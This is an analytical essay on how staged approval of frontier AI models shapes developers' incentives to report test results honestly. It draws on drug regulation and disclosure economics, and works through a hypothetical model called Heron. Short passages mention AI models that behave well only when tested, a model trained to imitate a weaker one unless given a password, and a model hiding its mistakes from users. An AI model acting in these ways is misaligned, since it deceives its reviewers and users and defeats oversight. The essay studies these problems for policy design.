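# Incentives in the Staged Safety Review and Approval of AI Systems

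## What is reviewed at each stage, and how a report can mislead

Staged safety review means approving a risky product in steps, with a new decision before each step and a real possibility of refusal. New drugs are reviewed this way. A company tests a molecule on animals, then healthy volunteers, then patients, before a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and several heads of AI companies have proposed something similar for the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models. A full sequence would require separate decisions before a large training run, internal use by the company, limited release to selected users and general release, with monitoring afterwards.

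Each period in the model's life is a stage, and the decision between two stages is a gate. The developer is the company that builds the model. The reviewer is whoever decides at the gate: a regulator, an outside auditor, or the developer's own board or safety committee.

The developer runs most of the tests, knows most about the results, and makes money if the system is approved. A truthful report would give the reviewer everything relevant that the developer knows, including unfavourable results and how hard the developer looked for them. Whether the developer has good reason to write such a report depends on the approval rules, which differ greatly between schemes.

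### Approval regulation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls the drug model "approval regulation". Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes the firm experiment with a product before marketing it, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The published version by Carpenter and Ezell (2024), *An FDA for AI?*, widened the definition so that the veto can cover any later activity, not only a sale. This matters for AI because a training run or internal use might also require approval.

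Safety review needs both testing and a veto. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government but gave it no power to refuse approval. Many licensing rules do include a veto, but base it on a fee or a form rather than on test results. When a regulator has both, the veto gives it leverage over how firms run their tests, and the results give it evidence for its decision. Carpenter and Ezell also identify two effects on the firm. The regulator probably has a higher bar for release than the firm does, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. A drug company also wants to stay in good standing with the regulator, because it earns most from its newest products and will soon need approval for another.

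In an early mathematical model that Carpenter and Michael Ting built in 2007, the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, but the regulator sees every experiment. Carpenter and Ezell concede that real drug regulation falls somewhat short of this. The model describes AI poorly, and much of the trouble with developers' reports arises because the regulator does not see every experiment.

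No US law yet joins the two halves for AI. *United States* (Tam), a lawyer's survey of the rules in late 2026, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that bills requiring evaluation before deployment have not become law. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In July 2026 a federal framework for evaluating models before public release was close to final, and *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about whether it was voluntary. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling it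 a de facto licensing system, though the government had not published the text.

### One model, five reviews

Suppose a developer expects a new model, Heron, to be the strongest it has built. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed series of reviews that a model like Heron would have to pass. The scheme takes its structure mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft types, and it includes a hypothetical new federal agency for AI with a certification board of independent experts and officials.

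Before training, Heron does not exist, so the developer can only submit plans and predictions. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use. Above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, it must apply for a Training Authorization, describing the model's design and data, the training timeline, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It must also forecast how capable Heron will be at several points during training and give a tolerance range for each forecast. The agency's board then decides whether training can go ahead, a decision the company's own leadership makes where no such agency exists.

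The forecasts are a clever part of the scheme because the developer has reason to avoid errors in both directions. If it predicts too much capability, it pays for security it did not need, and if it predicts too little, it risks a forced pause when the results exceed the forecast range. But the developer also runs the tests at those checkpoints, so it could keep Heron's results within the range by putting little effort into testing.

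Once training ends, the developer's engineers want to use Heron for their own work. The company usually makes this decision alone, and outsiders may not know it has been made. A sensible submission would contain the first capability results, the list of people with access and the plan for monitoring them. *Certified Safe* treats internal use as one category of deployment, with requirements suited to it (for example, fewer on bias if only trusted employees will use the model). Refusing approval loses no sales, but it makes the engineers less productive and may delay the next model.

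The next stage is limited release to a few hundred vetted customers. It requires two documents, which the agency and the developer draw up while training is still under way. The Certification Basis, written mainly by the agency, lists the requirements Heron must meet. The Project-Specific Certification Plan, written mainly by the developer, sets out the tests that would show Heron meets them. The developer then runs the tests, uses the results to argue that Heron meets the requirements, and gives the agency full access to the model so that the agency can repeat a sample of the tests. If Heron fails a requirement, the developer can change the model, which means redoing much of the testing, or ask for a narrower release in which the requirement no longer applies. If the agency refuses any release, the developer loses early revenue and neither side learns how Heron behaves with real users.

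General release is the stage that earns the developer money. Approval comes with a Model Deployment Card and Instructions for Continued Safety. The card states the permitted conditions of use and makes any other deployment illegal. This implies that a card for a few hundred customers would not cover the public, so the developer would have to make its case again. Outside this scheme, the company's leadership decides whether to release the model, guided by the company's published safety framework and perhaps by a government evaluation.

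After release, the agency must decide whether Heron may stay on the market. *Certified Safe* calls for periodic retesting, incident reports and inspections, and would let the agency suspend or revoke approval. Existing law requires incident reports but does not provide for revocation. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, from January 2027, and within 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A California state report of November 2026 proposed emergency powers to halt a model, but the state has no such power now, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If Heron were withdrawn at this stage, its developer would lose existing revenue and the trust of customers who have built products on it.

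A refusal costs the developer more once it has paid for training. Suppose the developer expects general release to bring in $3 billion (V, the value of approval), training costs $1 billion, and the developer is sure of passing every other gate at no further cost. A refusal before training would lose it the $2 billion profit it expected to make, while a refusal after training would lose it the full $3 billion, because the training money is already spent. The temptation to slant a report therefore ought to grow as Heron moves through the stages.

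Long contracts for computing power weaken that pattern. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece relaying other reports, puts Anthropic's commitments at no less than $518 billion over the next decade, about 80% of which cannot be cancelled. A company with such contracts cannot save the $1 billion by leaving Heron untrained unless it has another good use for the machines. Without such a use, refusal at the first gate hurts the company nearly as much as refusal at the last.

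### The safety case

Reviewers cannot tell from test results alone whether the results are good enough. Several industries therefore use a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In some countries, nuclear plants and railways need an approved safety case to operate. The developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

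A safety case has four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. The argument breaks the objective down into claims, for instance that Heron lacks every ability it would need to cause such an event. The evidence supports each claim, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

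A safety case improves on a checklist because the developer must explain why its tests are sufficient. But it still argues the developer's side, and the format doesn't require the developer to include results that would undermine the argument. Buhl and colleagues report that critics think safety cases give false assurance, that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, and that inadequate ones may sometimes pass because reviewers must rely on judgment.

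### Why AI fits the drug model badly

A conventional program starts from a specification, and an engineer can check the code against it. Heron is a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that data sets take the place of detailed specifications in such systems. Its worked example is a road-sign detector for a driverless car. Nobody can list all the images the camera might capture, so the engineers must test whether the detector mistakes a 30 mph sign for a 60 mph one. The paper's method covers image classifiers and similar components, not language models. A general-purpose model like Heron is even harder to check, because nobody can list its uses either.

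Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into bringing out the most a system can do. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model reason step by step. When researchers introduced it, capable models immediately performed better, with no change to the models. A low score on a dangerous task might therefore mean either that Heron cannot do it or that nobody tried very hard to get Heron to do it, and the score alone does not show which. *Certified Safe* asks testers to use whatever methods will be available to users after release, including further training if users will be able to do that.

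It can also be unclear which version of Heron the reviewer has approved. Developers keep training their models and changing the software around them, and customers make changes of their own. Carpenter and Ezell ask when these changes produce a new product that needs a new approval, and they have no firm answer. A drug regulator, by contrast, can pool the experience of thousands of patients because the molecule stays the same. Buhl and colleagues suggest building a margin into the safety case for a year of better prompting and software and a stated amount of extra training. They suggest writing a new case once changes use up that margin.

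Carpenter and Ezell raise other objections. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is. With AI, people may not have imagined the worst harms yet, and testers tend to study the scenarios they have already thought of. Banks' stress tests before 2008, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Test results can also mislead if the questions have leaked into the training data or if the model has learned to behave well when tested. US government agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, but no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Finally, a drug that fails review does no harm if it stays on the shelf, whereas a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter also wrote in an earlier essay that harms from AI may spread from one place to another and that many scattered groups might build such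 models.

They do not claim that approval regulation for AI is impossible, but *Certified Safe* is much more hopeful, because few companies train frontier models, they all follow roughly the same steps, and approval is a standard remedy when firms know more than the public. The two disagree less than this suggests. Both think outsiders can detect a very large training run from the computing power it uses. What happens to the model afterwards is harder to detect, and *Certified Safe* itself lists unapproved deployment, including secret internal use, among the problems that need significant further work before approval can succeed.

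### Six ways to mislead a reviewer

Heron's developer could mislead the reviewer in at least six ways, and only some of them involve saying anything false.

| What the developer does | Example | Is it a lie in law? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies a result | Heron completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the report says 14. | Yes |
| Omits a finding | Staff find that Heron hides its mistakes from users, and the report never mentions it. | Only if a rule requires disclosure or the silence makes another statement misleading |
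| Selects among results | The developer runs a test in eight set-ups and reports the three lowest scores. | Usually not, unless the report presents them as complete |
| Tests weakly | Testers give Heron one attempt and no tools, though customers will have both. | No, if the report describes the test accurately |
| Chooses not to test | Nobody checks whether Heron can help to make a pathogen, and the report says truthfully that the company has no evidence that it can. | No, unless a rule requires the test |
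| Submits a different version | The reviewer examines Heron with its safety training, and customers get a version without it. | Yes, if the developer says they are the same |

The last column is a rough guide and assumes that the report goes to a government agency. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, and it can be a crime to conceal a material fact by a trick. Silence alone is generally an offence only if the person had a duty to speak. If the reviewer is a committee inside the company, the same false statement may never reach an agency.

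The law has dealt most readily with outright deception. Boeing, which hid what it knew about unsafe systems while seeking approval for its 737 MAX, agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion. *Certified Safe* recounts how Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in regulators' laboratory tests but not on the road. An employee who defied his supervisors was the first to tell regulators. Researchers have shown that a developer could similarly disguise an AI model by training it to imitate a weaker one unless the user types a password.

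Weak or absent testing is harder to penalize, because the file contains no false statement and no hidden result. A penalty for concealing bad results may even discourage testing, since a company that would have to disclose a finding has a reason not to look for it. Requiring the tests, which is the first half of approval regulation, works only if the requirement is enforced. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 on condition of further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

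### Dishonesty and optimism

Two developers could submit the same favorable report on the same model. One might know about a dangerous result and leave it out. The other might disclose everything it has and sincerely believe that the model is safe and that further testing would waste time. Buhl and colleagues note that experts disagree significantly about how dangerous frontier AI is, so the second developer could be reasonable and honest and still be wrong.

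A developer that sincerely believes its system is safe will not falsify results, but it can fall into most of the other habits in the table. It may stop testing early because it expects to find nothing, discard an alarming run as a software fault, or fail to mention a late change to the model because it thinks the change is too minor. An outside observer cannot distinguish these habits from deliberate strategy.

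A developer that hides what it knows and one that is sincerely too optimistic call for different remedies. Fines, whistleblowers and a higher chance of detection work on the first but do little to the second, which has nothing to hide. Optimism is better countered by having someone else choose the tests and set the pass mark before the results are in, or by using evidence from actual use, as in the formal models of optimism that economists have applied to limited release. The capability forecasts in *Certified Safe* help to some extent with both, because the developer is penalized for errors whatever its motive. Independent experts who dispute the developer's reading of its data might persuade an optimist, but they can do little about data they haven't seen.

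A reviewer will rarely know which kind of developer it is facing. The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart within one company, where the people who think the model is safe may be the ones promoted to run the launch. Internal messages and logs of unreported test runs could often settle the question, but the developer holds them.

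## How later gates change what a developer reports at earlier ones

A reviewer who cannot see the developer's logs can still draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. Two economists argued in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers judge omissions so harshly that a seller does best to disclose everything. Those conditions rarely hold in safety review, so the developer has to weigh the consequences of admitting a problem against the chance that someone finds it at a later gate.

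### What silence tells a reviewer

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained the idea with a box of apples. The box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label gives no number, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the true number.

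Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended the argument to a seller that holds many pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot misstate them. He had regulation in mind as well as sales. The seller can always disclose everything, so it will choose another report only if that leaves the buyer with an opinion at least as favorable as the full data would. A rational buyer knows how sellers behave, so the buyer's opinions are right on average. Since they are also never too low, they cannot be too high either.

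Suppose Heron has a safety score between 0 and 100. A developer with a score of 100 will disclose it. The best score a silent developer could have is then 99, so a developer with a 99 will disclose too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", though Milgrom acknowledged that this was an extreme assumption. A reviewer of Heron doesn't know which tests the developer ran and can't check that the report is complete. If the report contains nothing about pathogens, the developer may have found something bad or may never have looked.

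Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used investors' doubt about whether company managers have any information to explain why managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move the share price. Under such doubt, managers publish good news and withhold bad news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) also found that this doubt leads to partial disclosure.

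If a reviewer can't tell which silent developers have run a safety test, even a few that haven't make it easier for others to withhold bad scores, which are the results the reviewer most needs to see. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, one developer in four has not run the test, and the reviewer judges a silent developer by the average score of all silent developers. Every developer that scored below 33 will then stay silent. The silent group consists of the untested quarter, whose systems would average 50, and an equal number of developers with low scores, which average about 17. The group's average is therefore 33, so a developer with a score of 20 does better by staying silent. Even if only one developer in a hundred has not tested, those with scores below 9 still stay silent.

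The reviewer at a gate can refuse any developer that submits no score. A safety case has this effect for every test on the reviewer's list, because it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. It doesn't help with tests the reviewer never thought of, because a reviewer who refused developers over every test they might have run would refuse everyone.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

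Requiring developers to disclose whatever they find, and punishing them for hiding it, can backfire, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause, and can then prove what it learned to customers. They compared a rule that lets firms stay silent with one that makes them publish what they learn.

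Suppose a firm would earn 80 after publishing a good test result and 30 after publishing a bad one, and it thinks the two equally likely. If firms must publish their results, customers know that a silent firm has not tested, and it earns 50. Testing raises its expected earnings to 55, so the test is worth 5. If firms may stay silent, customers suspect that a silent firm is hiding a bad result, and its earnings fall to 45. A firm that tests then earns either 80 or 45, an average of 62.5, so the test is worth 17.5. If the test costs 10, the firm will run it only if it can withhold a bad result.

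Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached a similar but starker conclusion, that a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, however, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information, some of which has no social value, and concluded that sellers should have to disclose. Herresthal studied a decision-maker with a higher safety standard than the party running the tests, as regulators usually have. When the decision-maker is inclined enough to keep the product on the market, letting the tester work in secret and choose what to disclose can benefit both sides, but only if they disagree strongly enough. If they disagree less, secrecy helps the tester but harms the decision-maker.

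I would not carry the case for voluntary disclosure over to frontier AI.

The harm in Polinsky and Shavell's model falls on the firm's own customers, who can use good news to decide what to buy. Much of the harm from a system like Heron could fall on people who aren't customers, and a developer's good news does little to help them. The effect on testing still applies, however.

Polinsky and Shavell note that a disclosure rule could not discourage testing if the government fully controlled which tests firms run. But real test requirements have gaps. US rules, for example, required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. Developers can also choose tests to their own advantage. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers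 choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A reviewer who wants to know how narrowly Heron passed will probably have to ask for the score in advance.

### The honesty condition

Suppose the developer has run the test and knows the result is bad. If it reports the result, it pays D for repairs and delay but still earns V, the value of approval. If it hides the result, someone finds it later with probability q. If it is found, the developer loses V and pays a penalty F.

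Reporting is worth V − D. Hiding is worth (1 − q)V − qF, which simplifies to V − q(V + F). Honesty therefore pays when

**q(V + F) ≥ D.**

Let V be 100, F be 50 and D be 30. For Heron, whose approval is worth $3 billion, this would mean a $1.5 billion penalty and $900 million in repair and delay costs. Reporting the result is worthwhile if q is at least 30/150, or 0.20. A developer will therefore hide the result if it sees a one-in-ten chance of detection, but report it if it sees a one-in-four chance.

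A developer with a more valuable model has more to lose from being found out, and so more reason to be honest. But an admission may also lead to refusal, and D must include that risk. Suppose repairs cost 10 and an admission carries a 20% chance of losing the approval, so that D is again 30. If V rises to 1,000, D rises to 210 and the required q is still 0.20. For a very valuable model, the repairs and the penalty hardly matter, so the developer reports only if hiding the result is at least about as likely to lose it the approval as admitting it. How often an admission should lead to refusal depends on how strict the gate is.

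A check before release deters more than an equally sensitive check afterwards. If the result is discovered after release, when the developer has already earned half of V, the developer loses only the other 50 and the required q rises to 0.30.

Being caught also has to cost the developer more than the repairs it put off. If the reviewer merely orders those repairs, hiding has an expected cost of qD, which is less than D unless detection is certain. More checks can't raise that cost above D. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) reports a related result. Under some conditions, information from other sources makes people reveal more when concealment is costly, but less when disclosure is costly. In that second case, people who expect the truth to come out anyway have less reason to pay to reveal it, so a better outside source can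 leave the decision-maker worse off.

### Fresh checks and repeated ones

If a single later check has a 0.12 chance of finding the hidden result, the developer's expected loss from hiding it is 0.12 × 150, or 18. Reporting it would mean a loss of 30, so the developer hides it.

A second, independent check with the same 0.12 chance of success raises the chance of detection to 0.226, because the result escapes both checks with probability 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.774. The developer's average loss from hiding the result is then 33.8, so it reports, which it would not do with either check alone.

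The calculation assumes that the second reviewer runs a new check. If the reviewer only rereads the file submitted at the first gate, any result the developer left out is still missing. The chance of detection then stays at 0.12 despite the second review, and the developer does better by hiding the result. To make honest reporting the better choice through the penalty alone, the reviewer would have to triple F from 50 to 150.

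Most real checks fall in between. A second reviewer might run new tests on some parts of the system and rely on the old file for the rest. With these numbers, there must be at least a 76% chance that the second check covers the hidden problem through fresh work, such as testing the model directly with new questions or asking the engineers which runs they left out.

A reviewer's choice of test also affects what the developer discloses beforehand. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) model a receiver of a report who can run a limited test, and a sender who sees which test the receiver has chosen. The best test involved some randomness, although a test without randomness would have been more informative. A reviewer who picks the test that reveals the most on its own may therefore get less voluntary disclosure from the developer.

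### The price of an early admission

A reviewer who learns of one problem has good reason to look for others. But extra scrutiny takes the developer's time and money, and a developer that foresees it will weigh it when deciding whether to report. Suppose that admitting a problem at the first gate leads to extra scrutiny at two later gates, and that the developer loses 5 at each. It now loses 40 by reporting instead of 30, and the required q rises to 40/150, or 0.267. Two fresh checks provide only 0.226, so the developer goes back to hiding the problem.

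| Fresh later checks | Chance of detection | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of reporting | Cost of reporting with added scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 18.0 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 33.8 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.319 | 47.8 | 30 | 45 |

A third fresh check would again make honesty the better choice for the developer, but only by a small margin. The reviewer could instead keep the added scrutiny below about 1.9 per gate. If the reviewer has the staff, a better solution is to give every developer the same close scrutiny, whether or not it has admitted anything. Developers then face no extra scrutiny for admitting a problem, and the reviewer is probably more likely to find what others have hidden.

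### Lock-in and amnesty

A developer may hide a result at the first gate without meaning to hide it for good, perhaps because it hopes that the next version will score better or that a repeat of the test will show the first run was a fluke. *Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of information, so someone deciding whether to disclose one result must also consider what they may learn and disclose later. In the paper's example, a drug company has trial results before the FDA has approved the drug and need not publish them promptly.

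By the second gate, however, disclosing the problem also means admitting that the first report was misleading. Suppose the reviewer imposes the full penalty of 50 for this but still allows approval once the developer has made the repairs. Disclosure now costs 80 and is worthwhile only if the remaining chance of detection is at least 80/150, or 0.533. At the first gate, 0.20 would have been enough. The developer and the executives who signed the first report therefore have a stronger incentive to stand by it.

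Because of lock-in, a developer may keep hiding a bad result even after the reviewer's methods improve. Suppose the reviewer announces a much better test for the second gate, with a 0.40 chance of finding the problem. A developer that hides the problem then loses 60 on average. One that has just discovered a bad result will report it, since it loses only 30 by reporting, but one that hid the same result at the first gate will keep hiding it, since it would lose 80 by admitting it.

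An amnesty window, in which developers can correct earlier reports without the penalty, reduces the loss from an admission back to 30. In this example, the locked-in developer would use the window, but only because the better test is coming. If the next check had a 0.12 chance of success, the expected loss from hiding would be only 18, and the developer would not come forward. The reviewer should therefore announce the better test and open the window at the same time.

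Developers that expect a free amnesty may hide results at the first gate and wait for it. This lets them delay repairs, and they may avoid them altogether if the reviewer cancels the tougher test. A small charge for late admissions reduces this temptation. With a charge of 10, a late admission costs 40, more than the 30 for reporting on time but less than the 60 for hiding. Any charge between 0 and 30 has the same effect in this example. Actual schemes for reducing penalties have to settle many details that this arithmetic omits.

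Developers must also believe the offer of amnesty. Once a company has admitted to hiding a dangerous result, the reviewer will come under pressure to punish it anyway. The reviewer therefore has to commit to the amnesty, binding itself in advance to a rule it may later want to break. Even a reviewer that keeps its word may be unable to stop a court or another agency from using the admission.

### Reports of progress that nobody can verify

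In the cases so far, the reviewer pays the developer nothing. The developer earns V from the market, and the reviewer influences the developer by delaying or refusing approval. Much of the economic theory of staged projects is about a funder who can also pay for good behaviour, and only part of it applies to safety review.

In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (2016), Green and Taylor studied a funder who hires a worker for a two-stage project. The worker can secretly divert the money instead of working. Everyone can see when the second stage is complete, but only the worker knows when the first is, so the funder has to rely on the worker's reports, which can easily be false. In a 2006 survey that Green and Taylor cite, 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often in estimates and status reports.

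A single fixed deadline works badly because a worker who has not finished the first stage as the deadline approaches sees little chance of finishing both and starts diverting the money. The funder would like to dismiss such a worker, but if it threatened to dismiss anyone who reported no progress, everyone would report progress, even those who had made none.

Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline, at which the funder asks whether the first stage is complete. The funder cannot verify the answer, but the answer is still useful because it determines what happens next. A worker who says yes gets a fairly short, firm deadline for the second stage. A worker who says no goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random until the worker reports progress. Someone who has finished the first stage prefers to say so, because probation risks cancellation. Someone who has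 not finished it has little reason to lie, because the lie would leave only a short time to complete both stages.

A safety reviewer cannot copy this contract because, unlike Green and Taylor's funder, it does not pay the running costs or set a reward that depends on the completion date. The reviewer can still attach different consequences to different answers. If Heron's developer says it has fixed a dangerous flaw, the reviewer can schedule a demanding test soon and treat failure as serious. If the developer says the flaw remains, the reviewer can allow more time, with some risk of closing the application. If the reviewer automatically refused every developer that admitted an unfixed flaw, it would invite the same false reports as the funder's threat of dismissal.

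The larger obstacle is that a reviewer can see whether a project is finished but not whether a model is safe. Green and Taylor's worker cannot collect the final reward without completing both stages. Heron's developer could lie about the flaw, release the model and earn money for months before anything went wrong. The idea carries over only if a developer that lies at one gate will probably fail the test at the next.

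Green and Taylor also found that the funder benefits from making each report of progress slightly burdensome, for example by requiring paperwork, even if the worker could give the same information without it. This suggests that a safety reviewer should require paperwork for claims that a problem is fixed. Requiring it for admissions of a problem would raise D and encourage developers to hide problems. Green and Taylor also found that the funder does worse when the worker cannot observe progress either, so keeping the worker uninformed is no substitute for honest reports.

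Feng, Westerfield and colleagues studied projects that suffer late setbacks and found that the sponsor should choose at random whether to cancel or extend them. This requires commitment, which is difficult when a project is close to completion, and a sponsor who cannot commit grants more time instead. A reviewer might well do the same for a developer that has already spent $1 billion on training, and the developer would expect this.

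### The order of the tests

Between gates, a developer can change its system as well as its report. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, asked how to arrange two tests when the applicant can alter itself, at a cost, before each one. Their reviewer pays nothing, announces a rule, and approves only applicants that pass both tests. Her first priority is never to approve an unqualified one. This makes their results easier to apply to safety review than Green and Taylor's, though they also require the reviewer to commit to her rule.

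Their example is a bank that must meet separate liquidity and leverage standards. If the regulator checks liquidity first, the bank can buy liquid assets for that test and sell them before the leverage test. It passes both tests without meeting both standards at once. Heron's developer could similarly make the model refuse almost everything before a misuse test, then reduce its refusals before a test of whether it answers legitimate medical questions.

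Such a detour can greatly reduce an applicant's costs when the two standards conflict. Qiu and Shan represent the applicant as a point on a plane, each standard as a line the applicant must cross, and the cost of a change as the distance moved. If the lines meet at 30 degrees, an applicant that only just meets the first standard but fails the second may be able to meet the second alone for half the cost of meeting both at once.

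The best arrangement of the tests depends on whether the applicant's changes are real improvements. If they are, the reviewer should run both tests at once and set them at the true standard. Every applicant that passes is then qualified, and no arrangement can do better. If the reviewer has to run the tests one at a time, a random order works equally well, provided that the standards do not conflict too sharply and the applicant does not learn which test came first. This is because an applicant that might face either test is usually better off preparing for both.

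If the applicant only disguises itself, the best arrangement is a fixed order with tests stricter than the true standard, even though a fixed order makes disguise easier. Suppose approval is worth 1 unit of effort to every applicant. An unqualified applicant will put up to 1 unit into disguise, so the reviewer has to set the pass marks high enough to keep it out even if it does. The raised marks also shut out qualified applicants that only just meet the true standard, unless they disguise themselves too. A fixed order lets more of them do so, without letting in the unqualified.

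That result should worry a reviewer who needs truthful reports. The approvals are correct, but some qualified developers pass by exaggerating, and their exaggerated results would carry over to a later gate. The model includes no later gate and no penalty for discovered disguise. The result also depends on the reviewer's priorities. If her first priority is to approve every qualified applicant and her second is to keep out the unqualified, the best arrangement when disguise is possible depends on the mix of applicants.

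It can be hard to tell whether a developer has improved a learned system or only disguised its problems. Training Heron to refuse dangerous biology questions is an improvement if Heron also refuses them when users phrase them in unexpected ways, but a disguise if Heron has only learned to recognize the wording of the test. The reviewer can make disguise harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them between gates. She can also rerun the first gate's tests at the second gate, on the exact version the developer wants to release, so that this version has to pass both gates' tests. She cannot rerun tests in this way for the plans and forecasts submitted before training.

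## How strict each gate should be when developers choose whether to apply

A developer that expects to fail a test can choose not to apply. Its choice depends on the cost of applying, the value of approval, and how often unsafe systems pass the tests. The reviewer's pass mark therefore also influences which systems developers submit.

### The c/V rule

Statisticians usually accept a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of declaring a useless treatment effective, without a very good reason for those numbers. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derived the acceptable chance from the applicant's finances instead. In his model, a regulator announces a rule for approving innovations such as new drugs. A company that already knows whether its product is good then decides whether to pay for a trial, and the regulator applies the rule to the results. The company earns money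 from approval even if the product is bad.

Let c be the test cost, V the value of approval and a the false approval rate, meaning the chance that an unsafe system passes. A developer that knows its system is unsafe expects to gain aV by applying and pays c whatever happens. It has nothing to gain by applying if

**a ≤ c/V.**

With c = 12 and V = 200, the false approval rate can be at most 6%. If it were 10%, the developer would pay 12 for an expected 20, so it would apply. At 5%, it would pay 12 for an expected 10, so it would not apply.

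Tetenov's regulator doesn't know how many bad products could be submitted and wants the best result in the worst case, which is a very large number of them. Anyone could think up thousands of worthless school reforms, for example, and hope that one passes by luck. A test looser than c/V makes some of these attempts profitable, while a stricter one rejects more good products without keeping out any more bad ones. A regulator with a reasonable estimate of the mix of good and bad products should be somewhat looser than c/V, accepting a few bad applicants to give the good ones a better chance. As the share of bad products approaches 100%, the best rule approaches c/V.

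Only a few companies can train frontier models, so a large number of applications is unlikely. This doesn't justify a looser gate for AI, because the rule deters only developers that know their systems are unsafe. Developers that mistakenly believe their systems are safe will still apply, and at a 6% rate, six in every hundred of those unsafe systems would pass. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, c/V is better treated as an upper limit, with the rate set further below it the greater the possible harm.

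The limit is already low for a valuable model. For Heron, with V at $3 billion and tests costing $15 million, the false approval rate can be at most 0.5%. The $1 billion already spent on training doesn't count towards c. To be 95% confident that a test meets the 0.5% limit, a reviewer would have to try it on about 600 models known to be unsafe and see none pass, and no reviewer has that many unsafe frontier models.

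An unsafe system may also be worth more than a safe one, for instance because safeguards annoy customers. Tetenov's general condition requires the rate for each kind of bad product to be below c divided by that product's value. If the unsafe version is worth 300, the limit therefore falls from 6% to 4%.

Developers are often unsure how good their product is. Tetenov showed that the rule still works for such developers under some conditions, including that the value of approval doesn't rise faster and faster with quality. In his counterexample, approval is worth nothing for a bad product, 1 for a neutral one and 10 for a good one, and a trial costs 0.5. A developer that thinks its product is 90% likely to be bad and 10% likely to be good expects a profit of 0.34 from applying, although the regulator expects a loss. An AI company hoping for one enormous success could be in a similar position.

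If developers knew exactly how good their products were, and good products were worth more to them than bad ones, the regulator would not need statistics. Tetenov found that the regulator could approve anyone willing to spend as much on testing as approval of a neutral product is worth, because only developers of good products would pay that much. But developers decide whether to pay based on what they believe about their products, so an overconfident developer would pay too.

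### Two gates

Tetenov's model has a single gate. The two-gate version below is a derivation made here, not a result from his paper.

Let c1 and c2 be the costs of attempting the two gates. Let a1 be the chance that an unsafe system passes the first gate, and a2 the chance that it then passes the second. Once it has reached the second gate, its developer expects a2V from continuing and must pay c2, so reaching that gate is worth a2V − c2. Before the first gate, the developer has only a chance a1 of getting that far and must pay c1 to try. It therefore has nothing to gain by applying if

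**a1(a2V − c2) ≤ c1.**

If a2V is less than c2, the developer would give up at the second gate anyway and has no reason to attempt the first.

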